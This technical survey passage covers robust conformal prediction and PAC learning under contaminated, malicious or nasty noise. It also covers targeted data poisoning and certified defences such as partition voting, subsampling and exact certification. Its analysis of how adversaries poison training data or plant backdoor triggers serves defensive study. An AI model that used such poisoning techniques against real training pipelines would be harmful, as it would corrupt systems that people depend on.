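Weighting the calibration data can help if the evaluator knows which sources are more reliable. Barber and colleagues give each calibration point a weight, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and replace the ordinary quantile with a weighted one. Their bound on the miss rate then contains the weighted average of the contamination. Suppose half of the calibration data comes from an audited source with no contamination and half from an unaudited source with 20%. With equal weights, the overall contamination is 10% and the prediction set's length can become infinite. If each unaudited point gets a quarter of the weight of an audited one, the weighted contamination is 4% and the length stays bounded. Unequal weights also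 reduce the effective sample size, which makes the cutoff noisier.

### Noisy data that raise coverage

The worst cases above require particular kinds of bad data. Clarkson and colleagues study when more ordinary contamination raises coverage and when it lowers it. Write G for the distribution of the bad scores. They show that coverage on clean examples is at least

1−α − ε × (average of G(q) − F(q)),

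where q is the cutoff computed from the contaminated data, and the average is over calibration samples. If bad scores tend to be higher than clean ones, in the sense that G(x) is never above F(x), the correction is zero or positive and coverage stays at 1−α or more. If bad scores are lower, coverage can drop. Setting G(q) to 1 recovers the bound α/(1−ε) on the miss rate.

In their regression example, clean errors have standard deviation 1, and 20% of the examples are contaminated, with errors whose standard deviation varies across simulations. With 1,000 examples each for training and testing, coverage on clean examples crossed the 90% target when the two standard deviations were about equal. For a perfect model with unlimited data, the formula for the mixture gives 87.5% coverage on clean examples when the contaminated examples have no error, and about 98% when their errors have standard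 deviation 3. The interval in the second case is finite, even though 20% contamination is above the breakdown point for length, because the contaminated errors are only moderately large.

Conformal prediction therefore keeps its coverage when the calibration data contain outliers with large errors, but examples with unusually small errors can reduce it. An evaluator who removes only the examples with the largest errors may make coverage worse, because those with unusually small errors remain.

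Wrong labels usually raise coverage as well. Clarkson and colleagues assume that each label has probability ε of being replaced by a random one. The replacement can depend on the true label but not otherwise on the input. They prove that coverage stays at 1−α or more if, for each class, the true label tends to score lower than any other label. A classifier that has learned the task reasonably well should satisfy this condition. The wrong labels then have high scores, which raise the cutoff.

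The extra coverage makes the sets larger. In simulations with five classes and 20% random labels, standard conformal prediction covered 95% to 99% of the clean labels, although its target was 90%. The average set contained 2.7 to 3.5 labels. The procedure overcovers clean labels because it is calibrated to cover 90% of all labels, including the random ones. With one neural network, the average set contained 2.7 labels, so it covered a random label about 54% of the time. To reach 90% overall, it had to cover 99% of the clean labels.

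Clarkson and colleagues propose a correction for this kind of noise, Contamination Robust Conformal Prediction. If the probability of each kind of label error is known, the noisy score distributions are mixtures of the clean ones with known weights. Inverting those mixtures gives an estimate of the clean distribution, which is then used to estimate how much the noise has raised coverage. The method lowers the cutoff to correct for this, with a margin for sampling error. In the same simulations, it brought coverage down to about 92%, and the average set contained 1.5 to 3.1 labels. With the neural network, the average set shrank from 2.7 labels to 1.5.

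This gain requires knowing the noise level, or at least an upper limit on it, which Clarkson and colleagues concede is not very realistic. It also requires label errors to be independent of the input given the true label. That assumption fails if the people who labelled the data tend to make the same mistakes as the model, for instance on blurred photographs. The wrong labels then have low scores, and coverage can fall instead of rising. The bound α/(1−ε) still applies if a fixed share of examples comes from such a source, so the stricter cutoff is a better choice than the estimated one for a safety guarantee.

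### Contaminated training data

If the calibration data are clean, contaminated training data cannot invalidate the coverage guarantee, because the guarantee holds for any fitted model. A model badly distorted by contamination makes larger errors on the calibration data, which raises the cutoff and makes the intervals longer and less useful.

Zhang and colleagues measure this damage separately from that of bad calibration data. They assume a stable training algorithm: replacing k of the n training examples never changes any prediction by more than Lk/n, for some constant L. Let ε₁ be the contamination of the training data and ε₂ that of the calibration data, with ε₂ below α. With unlimited data, the length then differs from that of the ideal interval by at most

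2Lε₁ + 2(1−α)ε₂ / ((1−ε₂)r),

where r is the lowest density of the clean scores in the region where contamination can move the cutoff. If few clean scores lie in that region, a small change in probability moves the cutoff a long way. For the normal errors above and 5% calibration contamination, r is about 0.12 and the second term is 0.78, while the exact worst case is 0.59. Finite samples add the usual sampling errors, which shrink as the samples grow.

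The first term has no breakdown point, since it never exceeds 2L, but L can be large. For example, Zhang and colleagues calculate L for median regression with a penalty λ on the size of the coefficients. If no input vector is longer than 1, L is 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, contamination of 5% in the training data can then change the interval's length by up to 1. A stronger penalty makes L smaller but leaves the model less able to fit the clean data. Ordinary least squares has no finite L, because one extreme training example can move its predictions arbitrarily far. That example can therefore make the intervals arbitrarily long, though it doesn't affect their coverage.

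Zhang and colleagues prove that, for split conformal prediction with absolute errors, every training algorithm has a worst-case deviation of the same order as the bound. Both terms of the bound are therefore necessary, and more data cannot remove the effect of either kind of contamination. The proof uses the simplest possible model, which predicts a single number, and errors with an asymmetric distribution, because with symmetric errors a small shift in the prediction barely changes the length. Similar upper bounds hold for two other common scores, one based on estimated quantiles and one that divides each error by an estimate of its typical size.

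Their experiments show the two effects. They trained a penalised median regression on 5,000 simulated examples and calibrated it on another 5,000, with a target coverage of 90%. Every bad example had the same input and an outcome of −80, while clean outcomes were within a few units of zero. The length of the prediction sets changed steadily as training contamination increased, whereas the effect of calibration contamination grew sharply as it approached 10%. The two effects compounded when both samples were contaminated. On a dataset about abalone shells, they tried milder contamination of the calibration data, such as shifted outcomes, extra variance and heavy-tailed noise. The length generally grew with the contamination, but over most of the range below 10% it changed less than it did with extreme outliers.

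### Splitting the data and voting

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first class of poisoning attacks designed for conformal prediction. In response, Yang, Li and colleagues proposed the Ensemble Conformal Predictor in 2026, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a partition-and-vote defence against a bounded number of poisoned training or calibration examples.

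*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) describes a defence against poisoned calibration data. A hash function, which computes a number from each example, assigns the examples to k parts. Each part produces its own cutoff and prediction set, and a majority vote over these sets decides which answers enter the final set. An adversary has to poison several parts to change the vote. The paper proves that coverage on clean data remains at least 1−α.

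The main drawback is that each cutoff comes from fewer examples. At a target of 90%, a part needs at least nine examples. With eight, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the cutoff is infinite. With exactly nine, the cutoff is the largest score. If all parts use the same scoring rule, an answer wins a simple majority exactly when its score is at or below the median of the cutoffs. With many parts of nine clean examples each, that median is close to the 92.6% quantile of the scores. For normal errors, this gives an interval of length 3.57 instead of 3.29, about 9% longer.

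A simple majority can also lower the breakdown point of the length if the adversary can choose which parts to poison. If the 999 journeys are split into nine parts of 111, each cutoff is the 101st smallest score in its part, so 11 huge scores make it infinite. Making five of the nine cutoffs infinite takes 55 bad examples, or 5.5% of the data, whereas making the cutoff from the pooled data infinite takes 100.

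An evaluator can get a guarantee against a bounded number of bad calibration examples without splitting the data. Replacing r scores moves the cutoff by at most r places in the sorted list. If an adversary may have replaced 30 of the 999 scores, the cutoff from the clean scores must lie between the 870th and 930th smallest recorded scores. The clean prediction set would therefore include every answer that scores below the 870th and exclude every answer that scores above the 930th.

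Voting is more useful for training data, where one bad example can change a whole model. The same paper handles poisoned training data with a score that combines the predictions of several classifiers. If each classifier trains on its own part of the data, a bad example can corrupt only one of them. But each classifier then learns from fewer examples, which tends to make its predictions less accurate and the prediction sets larger.

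## Learning a classifier from partly malicious examples

Bad training data can make a classifier inaccurate, but they cannot invalidate the coverage of a prediction set built from it and calibrated on clean data. Learning theory has a separate performance guarantee for the classifier itself, and the breakdown point of that guarantee depends mainly on how accurate the classifier has to be.

In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced the guarantee now usually called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives inputs labelled positive or negative by an unknown rule from a known class, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane in two. The learner must return a rule whose error, the probability of mislabelling a new input from the same distribution, is below a target e. It must succeed with high probability, say 95%, for every rule in the class and every distribution of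 inputs.

How many examples this takes depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number d for which rules in the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. Straight lines can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't split any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. On clean data, one known learner has an average error of at most d/(n+1) after n examples. For lines, this bound is 5% after 59 examples and 0.1% after 2,999.

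### A limit set by the required accuracy

In 1985 Valiant added malicious errors to the PAC learning model. Each example is clean with probability 1−ε, and otherwise an adversary supplies any input with any label. This is Huber contamination, except that the adversary can react to the examples the learner has already received.

Suppose two rules agree on every input except one, which appears with probability e. Rule A labels it positive and rule B negative. If A is the true rule, clean examples of this input arrive at a rate of (1−ε)e, all of them positive. The adversary uses every bad example to show the same input with a negative label, which happens at a rate of ε. The two labels are equally common when

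(1−ε)e = ε, which gives ε = e/(1+e).

If B is the true rule, the adversary does the reverse and the data look exactly the same. Whichever label the learner chooses for this input is wrong under one of the two rules, and the learner's error under that rule is e. An adversary with a larger share of the data can achieve the same result by supplying clean examples some of the time.

Kearns and Li (1993) proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that this limit holds for any learner, regardless of running time, and for almost any class of rules. Their proof uses separate sources of positive and negative examples, but the idea is the same.

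| Target error e | Contamination at which the guarantee fails | Bad examples per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 90,909 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 47,619 |
| 1% | 0.99% | 9,901 |
| 0.1% | 0.0999% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 100 |

The fraction of malicious training examples that a guarantee can tolerate falls almost in proportion to the permitted failure rate. By contrast, the certificate from 3,000 passes remained valid under nearly 90% Huber contamination at a required failure rate of 1%. Added training examples do more harm than added passes because the added examples can outnumber the clean examples on any rare input.

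A simple learner comes close to this limit by choosing the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest examples. In a large sample, the true rule disagrees with at most a fraction ε of the data. A rule with error above e disagrees with more than (1−ε)e, which is larger than ε whenever ε is below e/(1+e), so the learner will not choose it. But the required sample grows quickly near the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if the contamination is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least order e/Δ² + d/Δ examples. For lines and a 5% target error, this is about 1,300 examples at 4% contamination and 135,000 at 4.7%, ignoring constants.

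Random label errors do much less damage than malicious ones. Kearns and Li cite Dana Angluin and Philip Laird's result that, for some classes, efficient learners can tolerate any rate of random label flips below one half. At these rates, the correct label remains the more common one for every input because random flips affect all inputs equally, whereas a malicious adversary can concentrate errors on the inputs where they do the most damage.

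A learner that sees only positive examples tolerates much less contamination. Suppose each candidate rule accepts all but one of t inputs. The adversary supplies the excluded input as often as each of the others appears, so the learner cannot tell which one to exclude. Kearns and Li show that this is possible at a contamination of e/(t−1), where e is the target error rate. For rules that require some subset of 100 yes-or-no attributes to hold, a 5% target fails at about 0.05% contamination, compared with 4.8% when the learner also sees negative examples.

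### Adversaries that replace clean examples

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, study learning under what they call nasty noise. This is replacement contamination, except that the number of examples the adversary may replace is random and averages εn.

The lowest error a learner can guarantee is now 2ε. Suppose the two rules disagree on an input that appears with probability 2ε. The adversary flips the label on half of that input's examples, which makes the two labels equally common again. Each flip removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, so it shifts the balance by two, as changing a vote on a leaderboard does. A 5% target therefore fails at 2.5% contamination, and a 0.1% target fails at 0.05%. Bshouty and colleagues also prove that a polynomial number of examples is enough for any target above 2ε if the VC dimension is finite.

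Both limits assume that the learned rule always gives the same label to the same input. A rule that flips a coin on the disputed input would be wrong only half the time under either A or B. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) works out how much such randomised rules can gain. Bracketed percentages in the table below are the contamination levels at which a 5% target fails.

| Adversary | Lowest error, fixed labels | Lowest error, randomised labels |
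|---|---|---|
| Malicious | ε/(1−ε) (4.8%) | ε/(2(1−ε)) (9.1%) |
| Nasty | 2ε (2.5%) | 1.5ε (3.3%) |
| Nasty, learner knows the input distribution | 2ε (2.5%) | ε (5%) |
| Nasty, but can change only labels | 2ε (2.5%) | ε (5%) |

For malicious noise, a 1999 paper by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that no learner can do better than an error of ε/(2(1−ε)), but reaching that error required a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. Blanc's learner gets within x of that error with order d/x² examples. To label an input, it usually draws seven rules at random from a suitable mixture and takes their majority vote, but about one time in six it uses a single rule.

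The same learner has an error of at most 1.5ε under nasty noise. The unchanged examples contribute at most ε/2, and the learner may be wrong on all the examples that the adversary replaced, which adds ε. To show that no learner can do better, Blanc describes an adversary that uses two inputs, each with probability ε. It replaces almost all the examples of the first input with wrongly labelled examples of the second. The second input then has equal numbers of both labels, so the learner can only guess, which gives an expected error of ε/2. The few remaining examples of the first input all have the wrong label, but the learner can't distinguish this input from many rare inputs with correct labels, so it gets the first input wrong too, which adds ε.

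A learner that knows how often each input should appear would notice that the first input is almost missing, which is why knowing the distribution lowers the error to ε. A large enough clean sample of unlabelled inputs can replace a full description of the distribution. For a developer who can collect inputs from a trusted source but has to buy labels from an untrusted one, this could raise the tolerable contamination from 3.3% to 5% for a target error of 5%.

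A classifier with fixed labels can sometimes keep the gain from randomising. If no single input has much probability, the learner can flip one coin per input in advance and keep the results as labels, which barely changes the average error. The worse limits for fixed labels therefore apply only when some inputs are common.

### When seeing the sample does not help

A nasty adversary can see the sample and remove clean examples, but these limits require only the ability to remove examples. Blanc proves the 1.5ε limit for an adversary who picks a distribution in the total variation ball before the sample is drawn.

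*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* gives a more general way to remove the adversary's advantage from seeing the sample. The statistician collects a larger sample than the algorithm needs and runs the algorithm on a random subset. The adversary sees the large sample but not which points will be used, so it cannot tailor its corruptions to that subset. The proof uses order n⁴ points for an algorithm that needs n. For n = 1,000 that is about a trillion points, ignoring other factors, so the result is mainly theoretical.

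Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Suppose the data are uniform on an unknown subset of the integers from 1 to a million, and the task is to estimate the subset's size. The number of repeated values in a sample gives a good estimate, and about 1,000 points are enough against an adversary who deletes points without seeing the sample. An adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats, and the statistician then needs about a million points (both figures ignore logarithmic factors). When the set of possible data values is infinite, the equivalence can fail completely. In one later counterexample, a finite sample is enough for a learning task when the adversary adds points without seeing the sample, but no finite sample is enough when the adversary sees it.

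*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two noise models for polynomial-time learners. If an efficient learner achieves error e under malicious noise for every input distribution, another efficient learner achieves about e(1−ε) + ε under nasty noise at the same noise rate ε. With fixed labels, the lowest possible error under malicious noise is ε/(1−ε), which gives 2ε under nasty noise. Requiring the learner to be efficient therefore adds almost nothing to the gap between the two models.

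The result is very different when the learner only has to work for one known distribution, such as the uniform one. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), Blanc and colleagues construct a class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a thousandth of the rate. They can construct such a class for any other ratio between the two rates. These classes are built from cryptographic functions and codes, so the result does not show that ordinary classifiers have such a gap.

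For many natural algorithms the gap is at most a factor of two. Blanc and colleagues prove this for algorithms whose output does not change when the same input is added twice with opposite labels. A malicious adversary cannot delete a clean example, but adding the same input with the opposite label has the same effect on these algorithms. The adversary can therefore imitate one replacement with two malicious examples, one to cancel the clean example and one to add the new one.

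### Poisoning aimed at one input

So far the adversary has tried to raise the average error. In targeted poisoning, it wants the classifier to fail on one particular test input, such as its own loan application. It sees both the clean sample and the test input, and then replaces up to a fraction ε of the sample. The error is now the probability that the adversary can make the learner mislabel a randomly drawn test input. (A backdoor in a language model is a related attack, aimed at every input that contains a chosen trigger.)

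Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an adversary who corrupts a fraction ε of the training examples to cause an error on a particular test point. They prove that when some rule in the class is perfect on clean data, the best possible error is of order dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Without a target, the best error depends only on ε.

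To see why d matters, suppose the class allows any combination of labels on 100 rare inputs, each with probability 0.05%. In a million examples, each rare input appears about 500 times. If ε is 0.1%, the adversary can change 1,000 examples, enough to relabel every copy of whichever rare input comes up in the test. The other examples contain no information about that label, so the adversary can make any learner wrong on rare inputs at least half the time. Rare inputs make up 5% of all test inputs, so the error is at least 2.5%. An adversary who doesn't know the test input has to divide the 1,000 changes among the rare inputs and cannot push the error above about 0.2%.

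The matching upper bound comes from splitting the training data and voting, as in the defence for prediction sets. With about 7εn parts of about 1/(7ε) examples each, classifiers trained on the parts have an average error of at most 7dε on clean data. The share of inputs on which more than a sixth of them are wrong is therefore at most 42dε. The adversary can corrupt about a seventh of the parts, so the majority is still right on all other inputs. Hanneke and colleagues point out that the margin of the vote also certifies how many training examples can be changed without changing each prediction.

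The constants leave a wide range for the breakdown point. Linear rules on 100 numerical features have VC dimension 101. With a target error of 5%, the vote keeps its guarantee up to about 12 poisoned examples per million, while the example with rare inputs shows that no learner can keep it at 2,000 per million. Untargeted nasty noise needs 25,000 per million to break the guarantee. The vote's classifier is not linear. Hanneke and colleagues prove a weaker bound for learners that must return a linear rule, which grows with the cube of the number of features, and they leave closing the gap between the constants as an open problem.

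These results assume that some rule in the class makes no errors. In agnostic learning, where even the best rule makes errors, a deterministic learner, which always produces the same classifier from the same data, is much easier to attack. Consider predicting the toss of a fair coin from 10,000 earlier tosses. A learner that predicts the more common side is wrong half the time on clean data, and no learner can do better. But in about 95% of samples the number of heads is within 100 of 5,000, so an adversary who knows the next toss and can change 100 earlier ones, or 1%, can make the learner wrong about 95% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for every deterministic learner there is some distribution on which an adversary can raise the learner's error to at least twice the best achievable. The fraction of examples the adversary must change shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the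 sample size.

Randomised learners avoid this problem. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best excess error such learners can achieve, meaning their error beyond that of the best rule, is of order √(dε) up to logarithmic factors. The paper's learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of examples the rule gets wrong, so changing a few examples changes each probability only slightly. Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result, uses the same mechanism.

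The coin also shows why no learner can do better than about √ε when d is 1. A learner that does well on clean data must almost always predict heads when the chance of heads is 1/2 + √ε, and almost never when it is 1/2 − √ε. Its probability of predicting heads must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1 over a range of width 2√ε. This range contains about 2/√ε steps of width ε, so the probability must rise by order √ε in at least one of them. If the coin's chance of heads lies in that step, the adversary can shift the apparent chance by ε in whichever direction makes the prediction worse.

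Agnostic guarantees therefore hold only for even smaller amounts of targeted poisoning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess error for a class with d = 101 stays within 5% if at most about 25 examples per million are poisoned, compared with about 500 when a perfect rule exists. Chornomaz and colleagues also prove that a learner can achieve the same rate even if the adversary sees the learner's random choices before poisoning the data. This is possible because the distribution of the examples is fixed before the learner makes those choices.

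### What efficient algorithms can reach

Many of these guarantees depend on finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, which can take far too long. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) rules that require some attributes to be present and others to be absent. Kearns and Li show that an efficient algorithm that returned such a rule and came close to the e/(1+e) limit would also approximate set cover, a standard hard problem, better than any algorithm known at the time. Blanc's learner for malicious noise has the same difficulty, because it is efficient only if another procedure can find the best-fitting rule quickly.

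Kearns and Li also found a general way to make an efficient learner somewhat robust. Suppose the learner needs m = 1,000 clean examples. At a contamination of (ln m)/m, or about 0.7%, roughly one batch of 1,000 in a thousand contains no bad examples. Training on several thousand batches will almost certainly produce at least one good rule, and fresh data can identify a rule that is nearly as good. Blanc and colleagues extend this method to nasty noise. The contamination it tolerates still shrinks as m grows, so the method helps little with classes that need many examples.

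Linear rules are easier to learn if the clean examples lie at some distance, called the margin, from the boundary. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that tolerates malicious noise of order eγ√log(1/γ), where e is the target error and γ is the margin. Earlier efficient methods tolerated order eγ. With a margin of 0.01 and a target error of 5%, the new algorithm tolerates about 0.1% noise, ignoring constants, which is far below the statistical limit of 4.8%.

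Efficient algorithms come much closer to the limit when the inputs have a known, well-behaved distribution. Hanneke and colleagues credit Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long with an efficient algorithm for learning linear rules through the origin from such inputs, which is optimal up to a constant factor under malicious noise. Diakonikolas, Kane and Alistair Stewart later extended the result to nasty noise.

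## Certificates that count how many poisoned examples a prediction survives

A pointwise certificate guarantees that one trained system would give one particular input the same label even if an adversary had changed any r of the training examples. Learning theory instead bounds a classifier's error over many random inputs, whatever distribution the data come from. The certificate needs no assumption about the source of the data, because it compares the result of training on one dataset with the results for all datasets that differ from it in at most r examples.

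If a prediction survives any r changes to a training set of N examples, altering it takes at least r+1 changes. The smallest number of changes that alters the prediction, divided by N, is a finite-sample breakdown point for that prediction, where breakdown means a changed label instead of an infinite estimate. A certificate for r changes therefore proves that the breakdown point is at least (r+1)/N. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the smallest number that alters the prediction and notes that other authors report the largest number it survives, so published figures can differ by one.

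The breakdown point of a single prediction can be tiny. In a set of several thousand handwritten digits, Gupta and colleagues found a 0 that a linear classifier could misclassify as a 4 after an adversary relabelled two training examples. They also proved that finding the smallest number of changes that would alter a prediction is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers and an adversary who can only flip labels. Most practical certificates therefore give a lower bound on it.

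### Voting over disjoint parts

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such a certificate by splitting the training data and voting, as the defences for prediction sets do:

1. Use a hash of each training example to assign it to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Show a new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so each example stays in the same part whatever happens to the others. If parts were assigned by position in the file, inserting one example at the top could move every later example to a different part. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds.

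Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 101 models, each trained on one part of a 50,000-example dataset, vote 70 to 31. In the worst case, each change moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After 19 changes the vote is 51 to 50, and after 20 it is 50 to 51, so the certificate is r = 19. In general, r is half the winner's lead, rounded down, or one less if the lead is even and the runner-up would win a tie.

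Nineteen poisoned examples can affect 19% of the models, though they are only 0.04% of the examples. A majority vote is as robust as a median, but each model here learns from about 495 examples, and the certificate assumes that one poisoned example gives the adversary full control of that model's vote. A real attack may need many more poisoned examples, so the true breakdown point can be well above the certified one.

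Replacing an example counts as two changes because it removes an example from one part and may add one to another. The same vote therefore survives 19 added examples but only 9 replacements.

The certificate remains valid if the training data are already poisoned. It covers every dataset within r changes of the training set, so if the adversary made at most r changes, the clean dataset is covered and would have produced the same label. This also applies to inputs that contain a backdoor trigger, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protection assumes the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data.

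### The cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method with small neural networks on three image benchmarks: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column below gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images are still both correctly labelled and certified.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
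|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 (0.75%) |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 (0.85%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 (0.02%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 (0.01%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 (0.05%) |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 (0.01%) |

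No certificate can exceed half the number of models, so a large certificate requires many models, each trained on little data. This works for easy tasks. With 3,000 models, each model was trained on only about 20 digits and was right half the time, but the vote was right on 93% of test images. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowered both accuracy and the typical certificate, because the weaker models disagreed more. With 1,000 models, the vote was wrong on more than half the images, so no attack size meets the 50% standard.

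As in targeted poisoning, these figures let the adversary choose different examples to attack each test image.

The method loses much less accuracy if only the labels are untrusted. In a second version, each model learns general features from all the images without their labels, then uses only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, the vote was 89% accurate and certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels, or 0.8% of the training set. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates against general poisoning by using each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed pattern.

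### Random subsampling

A developer can also train each model on a random subsample instead of dividing the data into fixed parts. Jinyuan Jia, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong published a certificate for this method in 2021. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) derives it as a special case of a more general certificate.

Suppose an adversary replaces r of the N training examples, and each model trains on b examples drawn at random with replacement. The chance that a subsample contains at least one poisoned example is

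q = 1 − (1 − r/N)^b.

Poisoning changes only the models whose subsamples contain a poisoned example. If these make up a share q of all the models, then at worst they all switch from the winning label to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by 2q. The prediction is therefore safe if the lead was more than 2q of the vote.

With 50,000 examples, subsamples of 500 and a vote of 70% to 30%, q must stay below 20%, which allows 22 replaced examples. Partition aggregation certified only 9 from almost the same vote. Most of the difference arises because partition aggregation assigns examples to parts by hashing, so replacing one example can affect two parts. Random draws pick positions in the dataset, so a replacement affects only the subsamples that contained the original. The rest of the difference arises because some subsamples contain more than one poisoned example.

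However, this calculation uses vote shares averaged over all possible subsamples, which a developer can only estimate from a limited number of models. Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300, and the developer wants 99.9% confidence that the certificates for 10,000 test images with ten possible labels are all valid. The number of replaced examples tolerated then falls from 22 to about 12, or to about 19 with 10,000 models. Partition aggregation does not have this sampling error.

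### Limits on how far each example can change

Both methods treat a model as fully compromised once its training data contain a single poisoned example. This assumption is too pessimistic if the adversary can change each example only slightly, because random noise can then hide most of the change.

Rose and Oprea's framework, published in October 2026, handles four limits on the adversary together: how many training examples it can alter, how far it can move each example's features, whether it can change the labels, and how far it can move the test input. The last limit covers backdoor triggers. The adversary can replace examples but not add or delete them. For each model, the method draws a subsample, adds random noise to the features and optionally the labels, and trains on the result. It also adds noise to the test input before recording the model's vote.

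The vote shares depend only on the probability distribution of these randomised datasets and test inputs. If poisoning barely changes that distribution, it barely changes the vote. Rose and Oprea measure the change with f-divergences. For a clean distribution with density v and a poisoned one with density u, an f-divergence is the average of f(u/v) over the clean distribution, where f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = |x−1|/2 gives the total variation distance. (The divergence here compares randomised training sets, not the inputs that a system meets before and after deployment.)

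Once the divergences have upper bounds, the certificate comes from a small optimisation problem whose three unknowns are the vote shares, after poisoning, of the winner, the runner-up and all other labels combined. The prediction is certified if the winner stays ahead for every set of shares that the bounds allow. With total variation alone, the lead must again be more than twice the distance. Exact values for the hockey-stick divergences, a family that includes total variation, would give the strongest certificate obtainable from the vote shares alone.

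The difficulty is in bounding the divergences, because there are 50,000^500 possible subsamples in the example above. Rose and Oprea pair each clean subsample with its poisoned counterpart and group the pairs by the number s of poisoned examples they contain. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the adversary can move the features of each poisoned example by a distance of at most c. The total variation distance is then at most

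Σ P(s) × (2Φ(c√s/(2σ)) − 1), summed over s,

where P(s) is the binomial probability that a subsample contains s poisoned examples. The bracket is the total variation distance between two normal distributions whose centres are c√s apart. As c grows, it approaches 1 for every s above zero, and the sum approaches q, the value for plain subsampling.

The next table applies this formula to the same example, on the assumption that the noise leaves the vote at 70% to 30%.

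| Largest change to each example, in standard deviations of the noise | Replaced examples tolerated |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 145 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 33 |
| 4 | 23 |
| no limit | 22 |

In practice, noise also makes the models less accurate, which shrinks the lead and reduces the gain. In Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, limiting each change to a distance of 1 made the certificates substantially larger. With a limit of 2, or four standard deviations, they were almost the same as with no limit. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of distance 1, so the method helps only against very subtle alterations.

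The gains were larger for backdoors. One task was to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 after training on 13,007 images. The adversary could move both the poisoned images and the test image by a distance of 1. With 2% of the training images poisoned, the method certified over 45% of test images as correct. An earlier defence called RAB, which adds noise to the whole training set without subsampling, certified nothing useful beyond 0.5% poisoning. At 2%, about 260 images are poisoned, but a subsample of 100 contains only two of them on average, so the method needs much less noise to hide them.

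Adding noise to the labels improved on plain subsampling only in tasks with two classes, where some certificates extended to 3.5% of the training set. Rose and Oprea suggest that label noise is especially destructive because an example has many features but only one label. Plain subsampling was always the most accurate on unpoisoned data. The method also requires many models. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They do not yet understand how best to balance smaller subsamples against more noise.

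### Certifying a single training run

An ensemble's certificate applies only to the ensemble. For a single ordinary model, two related methods bound how far poisoning could have changed the model, given a fixed starting point and a fixed order of the training data.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates lower and upper limits for every model parameter after each training step, so that the range between them contains every value that poisoned training could have reached. If all models within the final ranges give an input the same label, the prediction is certified. With the simplest version, which calculates each range separately, training typically takes less than twice as long.

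These ranges can become too wide to be useful. Suppose each example pushes a parameter by between −1 and 1, and each training step averages the pushes over a batch. Replacing ten examples can then change the average by up to 0.2 in a batch of 100, but only by 0.002 in a batch of 10,000. The uncertainty accumulates from step to step. The method widens the ranges further by allowing all the poisoned examples to appear in every batch and by assuming the worst choice of examples for each parameter separately, although no single choice is likely to be the worst for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data.

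Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) developed an exact alternative in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They write the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each training example that records whether the adversary changed it. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack. The solver's bound on how much damage any attack could do is a certificate, which is exact when the solver finds an attack that does that much damage. The certificate can cover the accuracy on a whole test set after a single attack, whereas the ensembles' figures allow a separate attack on each input.

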